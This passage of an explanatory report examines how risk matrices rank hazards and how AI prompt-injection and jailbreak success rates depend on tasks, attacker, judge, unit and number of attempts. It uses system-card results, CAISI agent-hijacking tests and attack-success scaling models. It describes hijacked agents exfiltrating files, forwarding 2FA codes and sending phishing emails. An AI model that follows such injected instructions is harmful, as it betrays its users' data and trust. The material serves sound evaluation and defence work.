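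All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight used a layout in which a rare but enormous loss could fall in a yellow cell while risks with smaller expected losses fell in red ones. The papers also defined terms differently. For example, "frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another.

Thomas and colleagues take their main example from a published assessment of a drilling operation, with likelihood and impact each rated from 1 to 6. Five of the 30 papers numbered their levels in the opposite direction, with 1 as the worst, so the lowest score ranked first. Thomas and colleagues scored the drilling risks both ways. The expected losses use the middle of each cost range, with an assumed range of $20 million to $80 million for the blowout.

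| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | 20 | 6 | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | 15 | 8 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 12 | 5 | $2.5 million |

The blowout ranks last when 6 is the worst level, although its expected loss is about twice that of either other outcome. Reversing only the numbering, so that 1 is the worst level, moves it to first.

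The ranking also depends on where the boundaries between categories are set. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less and made each higher limit a fixed multiple of the one below it. With a multiple of 2.15, loss of well control ranked first. With 2.20 it ranked last, because one limit moved from 9.9% to 10.6%, which put its 10% probability in a lower category. With 2.25, blowout ranked last. No assessor could give a good reason for preferring one of these multiples, yet the choice determines what gets repaired first.

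Across the six papers that rated more than 15 outcomes, Thomas and colleagues also found that 83% of the probability ratings and 52% of the impact ratings fell between the ends of the scale. If ratings were spread evenly over five levels, 60% would fall in the middle three, so only the probability ratings look bunched. *Risk matrix input data biases* (Smith, Siefert and Drain, 2009) reports the same bunching of likelihood ratings in industrial data, along with a tendency to rate consequences too high.

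Talbot (2023) offers an explanation for why ratings cluster in the middle that doesn't involve bias. An organisation that faces likely catastrophes won't last long, and people don't bother to record trivial risks, so the risks that reach a matrix are mostly middling. This may well explain part of the clustering, but it doesn't rule out bias. Whatever the cause, clustered ratings distinguish between fewer risks.

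### Spacing the categories by constant factors

The best repair is to define each category as a constant multiple of the one below it. Suppose each likelihood level is *a* times as high as the last, and each impact level *b* times as high. For a typical risk at likelihood level *i* and impact level *j*, with probability *p* and loss *L*:

$$\log(p \times L) = \text{constant} + i \log a + j \log b$$

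If a step up multiplies expected harm by the same factor on both scales, the sum of the level numbers tracks the logarithm of expected harm. If the factors differ, the levels need weights. For example, if a step up multiplies expected harm by 5 on the likelihood scale and by 10 on the impact scale, a likelihood level should count for about 0.7 of an impact level, which is the ratio of log 5 to log 10.

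Multiplying the level numbers doesn't work here. On a five-by-five matrix where each level on both scales rises by the same factor, the five cells whose levels add up to 6 have the same typical expected harm, but their products are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Under the NPSA's grades, the middle three would be high risks and the other two only moderate. Multiplying therefore ranks rare catastrophes and constant nuisances too low, including the invented company's misquoted charges, at 5 and 1. Adding the levels gives 6 for the charges and 5 for the leak, which matches the order of their expected costs. That is partly luck, because the company never checked that its levels rose by the same factor. In the drilling example they don't, and adding gives 9 for the lost fluid and 8 for each of the others, so the blowout still doesn't come first.

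Organisations with good data already use categories of this kind. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK's Ministry of Defence, gives examples of a likelihood band from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year and a severity band from 1 to 10 casualties. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes relieve some of the problems of linear ones. Logarithmic axes also avoid Cox's result about the top left cell, because a band with a lower limit above zero doesn't include risks arbitrarily close to zero.

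The width of the cells still limits what a risk matrix can rank. If a likelihood band runs from 1% to 5% and an impact band from £10,000 to £100,000, the expected harm in that cell runs from £100 to £5,000, so two risks with the same rating can differ almost 50-fold. Neighbouring cells also overlap. In the cell for impacts ten times as large, expected harm starts at £1,000, so a risk there can have a lower expected harm than one in the cell below.

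Wide cells also make it hard to see whether a repair has worked. If one likelihood level covers failure rates from 1% to 5%, a filter that cut an AI assistant's failure rate from 4.5% to 1.1% would remove about three-quarters of the expected harm without changing the rating. A filter that cut the rate from 5.1% to 4.9% would lower the rating by a level but remove only about 4% of the expected harm.

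Narrower bands reduce both problems, but only if assessors can place a failure in the right one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that historical data are sparse or absent for many AI risks, particularly severe, low-probability ones, and that using expert judgement to fill the gap remains underexplored. The top impact category also usually has no upper limit. In the drilling matrix, it covers every loss above $20 million. Thomas and colleagues point out that this gives a $20 million loss the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil disaster cost BP.

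### How people read matrices

Even a well-built matrix is useful only if people read it correctly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. The experiments used the likelihood bands from the UK's National Risk Register, in which each level is five times as likely as the one below. Participants saw one or two unnamed flood risks at a time and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

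In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short text. Average scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.75 out of 18. Only the people who saw the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than those who saw the text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the scales. Half the participants saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the other half saw powers-of-five labels (1, 5, 25, 125, 625). The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the powers-of-five labels. Some questions asked how many times likelier one risk was than another, which the powers-of-five group could work out directly from the axis. When the researchers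 left those questions out, that group still scored clearly higher.

The labels mattered more than the grid. People who read a text with the new labels and a separate key averaged 10.91 correct answers out of 18, close to the best matrix result of 11.05. So an organisation that writes its risks in a list could get most of the benefit by using better numbers. Even the best group got about seven questions wrong, but most participants were new to matrices, and professionals who use them every week may do better.

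The colours in a risk matrix can also bias decisions. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a research leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that people favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this, and they are also the most likely to use matrices at work. A team with this bias would choose a filter that cut the failure rate from 5.1% to 4.9% if that changed the cell's colour. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

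### The case for matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics but deny that it matters much in practice. Talbot argues that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. In one example, assessors rate it unlikely that somebody will slip on water from a leaking pipe in the office kitchen, then check the incident reports and find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. The overall rating rises only from very low to low, but the assessors have learned that slips are more common than they thought. Talbot adds that they should fix the pipe anyway, since a plumber would probably cost very little. That is sensible, but it depends on the cost of the repair, which isn't on the matrix.

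Talbot also blames much of the trouble on vague definitions. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage, a stolen briefcase or an email to the wrong address, and people with different events in mind will give different ratings. Talbot recommends naming the consequence, the asset, the source and the event. This is good advice for AI failures, because "prompt injection" is too vague to rate. A team can at least start to estimate how often an outsider's email will make the assistant forward a customer's file, and what the resulting claim would cost.

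Clear definitions address much, but not all, of Cox's complaint about ambiguous inputs. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which the guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 0.9, yet participants took it to mean anything from 0.43 to 0.99. Splitting a vague risk into precise ones can also understate it. Talbot lists nine ways for sensitive information to get out. If each independently has a 2% chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one is about 17%. The National Risk Register's bands would place each of the nine one level below the combined risk. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users of a matrix can't add risks up, so they can't combine nine low ratings into a medium one.

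Better definitions don't fix poor resolution or reversed ratings, because Cox shows that both occur even when likelihood and impact are known exactly. Anyone with those exact values could multiply them and rank every pair of hazards correctly, contrary to Talbot's reply that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of hazards. Real estimates are uncertain, so multiplying them will sometimes rank risks wrongly too, but a matrix adds rounding errors to the errors already in the estimates. Talbot's objection that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix is stronger, because a larger matrix has smaller cells and fewer reversals, although it can't eliminate them.

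In a later article, Talbot concedes that multiplying the ratings sets matrices up to fail, but calls this easy to fix. He also argues that matrices were never meant to allocate resources, since the international standard on risk management leaves that to a later stage. Many organisations skip that stage. The NPSA ties the grade to how urgently someone must act, and Thomas and colleagues report that most companies require action on every red risk. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that even a perfect ranking would be an unreliable guide to spending when the benefits of the measures are uncertain and correlated. For example, two filters built on the same detector may both fail against the same new attack, so a company that can afford two safeguards might do better to buy one of the filters and an unrelated safeguard ranked lower.

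Talbot is right that it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth if the team will deal with the whole top ten, but the exact ranking matters a great deal if the team has time for only one repair before the next release.

Critics and defenders of risk matrices disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, and Talbot agrees. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* describes the preferred practice as treating the colours as indicators that assist a decision. Thomas and colleagues want to abolish matrices but accept that using one may be better than doing nothing. However, they know of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Talbot complains that there is little research on the benefits. Talbot also points to the many successful organisations that use matrices, but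 plenty of unsuccessful ones use them too. The evidence that the discussion around a matrix is useful therefore comes largely from practitioners' experience. A team could have the same discussion while writing down ranges for each failure's probability and impact, and could still draw a matrix from them afterwards.

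## What a measured failure rate is a rate of

Writing down a range for a failure's probability works only if everyone knows which probability they are estimating. "The likelihood that a malicious email hijacks the assistant" doesn't settle that. Two teams could test the same assistant, measure 6% and 60%, and both be right, because a failure rate depends on five conditions:

- the tasks and prompts that the testers try
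- the model, with its settings and safeguards
- the attacker, if there is one
- the judge that decides what counts as a failure
- the unit, such as an attempt, a task, a campaign, a user or a year

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers can change a harm rate without changing the model, by changing how they attack, score or sample, even though people write about the rate as if it belonged to the model.

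### Tasks, settings and safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains prompt injection results for several of the company's models when they write code, operate a computer through its screen, or browse the web. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model and setting | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
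|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5, with thinking | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 fails about as often as Opus 5 in coding and computer use, but eight times as often in browsing. With thinking on, Opus 4.8's failure rate falls by more than half in coding but rises by about three-quarters in browsing, so whether thinking makes this model safer depends on the task. Safeguards affect the rate just as much. Anthropic's "auto mode" checks incoming material for injected instructions and blocks dangerous actions. With it switched on, none of the 1,290 attempts against Mythos 5 in browsing succeeded.

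The columns differ in attacker and number of attempts as well as task. In coding and computer use, Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts per scenario. The browsing attacks came from professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic also chose browsing scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, so the browsing rates don't reflect how often an agent would come across a malicious page in ordinary use.

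### NIST's hijacking experiments

CAISI's hijacking tests show the effect of changing the attacker while keeping the model the same. CAISI's staff used AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. They spent several days fixing bugs in the suite and adding more serious malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

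The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version. An assessor who looked only at those results would have lowered the likelihood rating. But CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks specifically for the new version, and these raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The same attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's set-up.

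CAISI's five planted tasks were the harmless email, the malicious program, the theft of files, sending a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. Some succeeded much more often than the 57% average for a single attempt, and others much less often. The malicious program had both a high success rate and severe consequences, since it could enable many other attacks.

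Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%, though it changed the rates for individual tasks considerably. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success in every case, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded in practically all of them. Even with a 10% chance per attempt, at least one would have succeeded about 93% of the time. Many of the cases where all 25 attempts failed must therefore have had a far lower chance of success per attempt than the average suggests.

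CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and found at least one successful attack on every model. If the whole contest counts as one trial for each model, every model's failure rate is 100%, although the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. Attacks written for the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. A test that reuses old attacks may therefore understate a model's failure rate if those attacks were written for a weaker model.

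### Attempts, scenarios and answers

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 in computer use show how the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. There were 14 scenarios, so each row in the table covers 2,800 attempts. "Probes" are checks for injected instructions in whatever a tool returns.

| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
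| Without thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| With thinking and probes | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Without thinking, with probes | 3.75% | 9 of 14 |

Without probes, the model looks safer with thinking off if failures are counted per attempt, but safer with thinking on if they are counted per scenario. The percentages correspond to 200 successful attacks with thinking on and 174 with it off. With thinking on, the attacker broke fewer scenarios but averaged about 29 successes in each one it broke, compared with about 19 with thinking off.

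The better unit depends on the attack. Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents each read the page once, the rate per attempt determines how many follow the instruction. An attacker who wants one company's files and can keep trying needs only one success, so the scenario count is more relevant. That count is a form of ASR@k with k = 200, and it would be lower for an attacker with fewer attempts. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target's exact set-up and risk detection with each attempt.

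With only fourteen scenarios, a difference of two could easily be chance. If one attempt in 200 works on average, a test with 200 attempts will break the scenario only about 63% of the time. Adding probes reduced the number of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 with thinking, yet the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. The same thing happened with Mythos 5 in coding, where broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 of 40. These increases are more likely due to chance than to the probes creating new weaknesses.

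*Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, tests seven attack templates on each of 130 pairs of tasks and counts a pair as broken if any template works. If exactly one template worked on each pair, the failure rate would be 100% counted by pair and 14% counted by trial.

Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But it had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per answer is the relevant one for real use because users receive individual answers.

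### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers have to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two measured rates support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and the rates measure them well ("measurement validity").

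Their main example of incoherence comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, an older open model. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the first, the researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request, eight at each of 49 settings, and picked the most promising. For the second, they generated only one. A request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the gap may reflect the number of tries rather than the quality of the method.

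Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by sampling 49 answers at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which can produce at least one success over many tries.

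The prompts used in a test can make its measured failure rate invalid. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The set also had ten requests on political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. A high rate of answering such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

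They also warn against comparing different kinds of harm, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. A model may seem more prone to producing adult content than to helping with crime only because the prompts about adult content were easier to get answered. A repair queue depends on this kind of comparison, since its failures usually come from different tests. The comparison makes sense if each set of prompts reflects what people actually ask the system.

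The prompts in standard tests often differ from what ordinary users write. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show that the test prompts differ from what attackers write.

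### How the judge changes the rate

Judges make mistakes in both directions. If a judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failed attacks, and the true success rate is *a*, the measured rate will on average be:

$$\text{measured rate} = t \times a + f \times (1 - a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60%. The judge gives the first rate if it recognizes 76% of a system's successes and wrongly counts 16% of its failures as successes, and the second if those figures are 90% and 30%. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed which model appeared more vulnerable to a jailbreak. The jailbreak succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based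 judge, but on 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

False alarms inflate a measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of attempts, and a judge catches 90% of those failures but wrongly flags 2% of the other attempts. The measured rate will be about 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) measured how much judges differ. Automated attackers tried to get three Anthropic models to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests, and a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then judged 6,840 flagged attempts again. The most lenient, GPT-6 Astra Pro, confirmed 66.5% of them, and the strictest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20.0%. The table shows how the success rate depends on the number of judges that must agree, for the two kinds of attack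 that Franco ran in full against all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does under stricter rules. Opus 4.8's rate falls more than sevenfold from the top row to the bottom. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. The judges saw only flagged attempts, so they could remove false alarms but couldn't find successes the scoring model had missed.

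The other four conditions affect these figures too. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than the other two did. Half of the attempts were single persuasive prompts, and half were searches in which the attacking model rewrote its prompt in response to the answers. Franco counts each search as one attempt, although it is closer to a short campaign. Fable 5 refused 44% of attempts, returning nothing. If only answered attempts count, its rate under the search attack rises from 5.02% to 9.74%, close to Opus 4.8's 10.13%.

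### Error bars

Even with all five conditions fixed, a measured rate is an estimate from a limited sample. Opus 4.8 with thinking gave way on 200 of 2,800 computer-use attempts. If these attempts were independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0714 \times 0.9286}{2800}} \approx 0.0049$$

The standard error is about half a percentage point. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 6.2% to 8.1%.

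But the attempts came from only 14 scenarios, and all 200 successes fell in seven of them. Even if the successes were spread evenly across those seven, the success rate would be 14.3% in each of them and 0% in each of the others. Treating those 14 rates as the data gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points and a range from about 3% to 11%. A less even spread would widen the range. The 2,800 attempts therefore provide at most as much information about computer-use scenarios in general as about 170 independent attempts would.

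The reason is that a second run on the same prompt mostly repeats what the first one showed. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt or scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in the same group. With 200 runs per scenario, a correlation of only 0.08 gives a design effect of about 17, so 2,800 attempts are equivalent to roughly 165 independent ones.

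More runs on the same 14 scenarios would narrow the range very little, but more scenarios would narrow it a lot. Repeated runs still help a team measure how often a particular scenario fails, for instance before and after a repair. A team with the raw data can estimate the error using software such as *evalci* (2026), which resamples whole groups of answers instead of single ones. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, because error estimates from fewer groups tend to be too small. With 14 scenarios, even the range from 3% to 11% may be too narrow.

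An adaptive attacker adds another form of dependence between prompts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred. To run a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

The gap between 7.14% and 6.21% is therefore no evidence that thinking makes Opus 4.8 less safe in computer use. It would be too small to rule out chance even if all the attempts were independent. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than fourfold in all three kinds of work. Smaller improvements take large samples to confirm. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a 1% failure rate.

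These error bars don't account for the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 141 answers from a safety test, varied the wording of their instructions, and repeated the runs. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rate, and judges' disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political attitudes, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

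Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and eight repetitions raised the cost to 120 times the original and cut the error by only another 5%. Averaging over judges makes a rate more stable, but it can't correct a mistake that all the judges share. People have to check a sample of the verdicts to correct that.

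### What a likelihood label leaves out

A rating such as "likely" leaves out all five conditions and the error bars. The invented company's assistant misquotes 2% of delivery charges. A customer who asks ten such questions a year has about an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the errors are independent. At 20,000 questions a month, the company is almost certain to make mistakes every month. An assessor could therefore defend "unlikely", "possible" or "almost certain", depending on the unit. If one assessor rates the misquotes per question and another rates the leak per year, the ranking of the two risks reflects the difference in units as much as the failures themselves.

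A label such as "likely" also goes out of date without anyone noticing. If the company changes its model or adds a safeguard, the old rate no longer applies, but the label stays in the risk register. An assessor who can see which version the testers used knows when to ask for a new test.

Some of the conditions fit into a short label. The unit takes two or three words and should come first because it can change the number so much. Describing the attacker takes a few more, such as "no attacker", "known attacks" or "adaptive, 200 attempts". The label can also name the model, its settings and its safeguards. The tasks and the judge are harder to summarize, so the label should name the test and leave the details to a separate record. Kaur's template for such a record has 22 fields, far too many for a label.

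For Opus 4.8, an entry might read "Hijacking in computer use: 3–11% of attempts; adaptive attacker; with thinking, no probes; Shade test, July 2026." The entry for the delivery charges might read "Wrong charge: 2% of questions; no attacker; current model; checked against the price list." The company can't compare the two rates until it estimates how many attacks and how many questions it will face in a year.

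## How success grows with attempts and effort

The AI's failure rate per attempt equals an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker tries once. Most attackers can try again, and someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can have a program send the request a thousand times. An attack-success curve shows how success grows with more attempts by plotting ASR@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, against k.

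### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

That formula is for a single task. A test covers many tasks, some harder than others, so ASR@k is the average of this expression over all of them, each with its own *p*. It is tempting to average the *p*s first and use the formula once, but the answer comes out too high. With two attempts, if *m* is the average of *p* and *v* is its variance:

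$$\text{ASR@}2 = 2m - m^2 - v$$

The shortcut leaves out *v*. It overstates success for every *k* above 1, unless all the tasks are equally hard.

The error can be large. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, against strong prompt injections. The second column of the table shows the results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other columns are calculations.

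| Attempts | Measured | If every task had *p* = 4.7% | If 63% of tasks had *p* = 7.46% and the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

A single fixed *p* nearly matches the measured figure at ten attempts but is far off at 100. If *p* varies between tasks in the very simple way assumed in the last column, the results almost exactly match the measured figures. The real variation is probably more complicated, but some tasks must have been far harder than others.

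Attempts succeed on the easier tasks first, so the tasks left for later attempts are harder. Over the first ten attempts, the success rate on the unbroken tasks was equivalent to 4.0% per attempt. Over the next 90, it was about 0.65%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the later Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, but the breach rate rose only to 78.6% after 200 attempts.

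The measurements up to 100 attempts are consistent with two possibilities for a more persistent attacker. If Opus 4.5 was immune on 37% of tasks, success would stay at 63% no matter how many more attempts the attacker made. If the share of unbroken tasks instead kept shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts, success would reach about 79% at 1,000 attempts.

### Two attacks that swap places

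Variation between tasks can also change which of two attacks is more dangerous. Suppose attack A always succeeds on 5% of tasks and never on the others, while attack B succeeds 0.8% of the time on every task.

| Attempts | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 5% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 5% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 5% | 55.2% |

A tester who tries each attack once per task will report that A is six times as successful as B. Increasing only the number of attempts reverses this ranking. B overtakes A at the seventh attempt and is eleven times as successful after 100.

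Which attack to fix first depends on who is attacking. If a criminal sends one malicious email to each of 10,000 companies, A hijacks about 500 assistants and B about 80. If a rival wants one particular company's customer list and can send 100 emails, A has a 5% chance of working and B has a 55% chance.

The two attacks also need different fixes. A team can stop A completely by finding the vulnerable tasks and taking the dangerous tools away from the agent during them. B has no particular set of vulnerable tasks, so the team has to lower its success rate everywhere, and the benefit depends on how many times the attacker tries each target. Halving B's success rate to 0.4% halves the number of assistants hijacked in the mass mailing. If the attacker makes 100 attempts at one company, the same change lowers the chance that at least one succeeds only from 55% to 33%. With 1,000 attempts, the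 chance falls only from nearly 100% to 98%.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes a thousand runs on every task. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that uses a small number of attempts to estimate how *p* varies between tasks, then calculates the rest of the curve from that estimate.

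SABER assumes that the tasks' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, *α* and *β*, set its shape, and its average is *α*/(*α* + *β*). A small *α* puts many tasks close to zero. Under this assumption, if *j* attempts at a task have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

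With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the chance of success is 9.1% on the first attempt, 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100. The chance falls because a task on which 100 attempts have failed is likely to be a hard one, not because the attack has become weaker.

Multiplying the chances of failure together and simplifying for large *k* gives the curve:

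$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1 - C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is a constant that depends on *α* and *β*. The share of unbroken tasks follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. If *α* is 0.4, each tenfold increase leaves about 40% of the tasks that were still unbroken. A larger *α* means faster progress for the attacker. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite at one point, but their formula is clear.)

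Small errors in *β* would distort *C*, so the version of SABER that usually performed best avoids *C* altogether. It starts from the success rate that the testers measured at *n* attempts and uses *α* only to extend the curve:

$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 100 attempts break 60% of tasks, leaving 40% unbroken, and the fitted *α* is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts would leave about half of that 40% unbroken, so the predicted ASR@1000 is about 80%.

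Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They used all twelve combinations of three jailbreaking methods, two older models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each combination, they predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request and compared the prediction with the measured value. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the usual method.

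The usual method does badly because it treats each request's observed success rate as exact. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, it gives the request no chance of ever succeeding. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The experiments also include two attacks whose ranking reversed as the number of attempts grew. With one attempt each against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text succeeded more often than a crude method that randomly alters a request's spelling and capitalisation. The crude method was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. A defender who blocked only the attack with the higher single-attempt score would have left the more dangerous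 one available to a persistent attacker.

SABER's predictions were good overall, but in nine of the twelve combinations they were too low, by up to six points, and so understated the risk. Every combination also involved an attack that eventually worked on most requests, so there were many successes to fit. A team testing a robust model may see only a handful of successes in thousands of runs, which is too few to estimate *α* well.

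The Beta assumption matters too. A Beta curve that matches Opus 4.5's success rates at one and ten attempts would reach about 85% at 100, well above the measured 63%. This isn't a fair test of SABER, because SABER uses the number of successes on each task instead of two averages. But it shows that curves that agree on early attempts can differ widely later, because later success rates depend on the hardest tasks, and early attempts provide little information about them.

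### Power law or exponential

Whether a patient attacker eventually breaks everything depends on the hardest tasks. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out the mathematics at Harvard. They show that for large *k* the share of unbroken tasks is approximately:

$$1-\text{ASR@}k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}$$

The exponent *ν* plays the same role as SABER's *α*. The new term, *μ*, depends on *q*, the attack's lowest success probability on any task. If some tasks are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, *q* and *μ* are both 0, and only the slow power law remains. If even the safest task has some chance of failing, *μ* is approximately *q*, and the exponential term eventually dominates.

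If every attempt on every task has at least a 0.1% chance of success, the share of tasks still unbroken after *k* attempts can't exceed 0.999^*k*, which is 90% after 100 attempts, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. With a power law, a small *ν* can leave a substantial share unbroken after any number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. In the earlier example, attack B is certain to succeed eventually because each attempt has at least a 0.8% chance, while attack A has no minimum chance above zero and its success rate never exceeds 5%.

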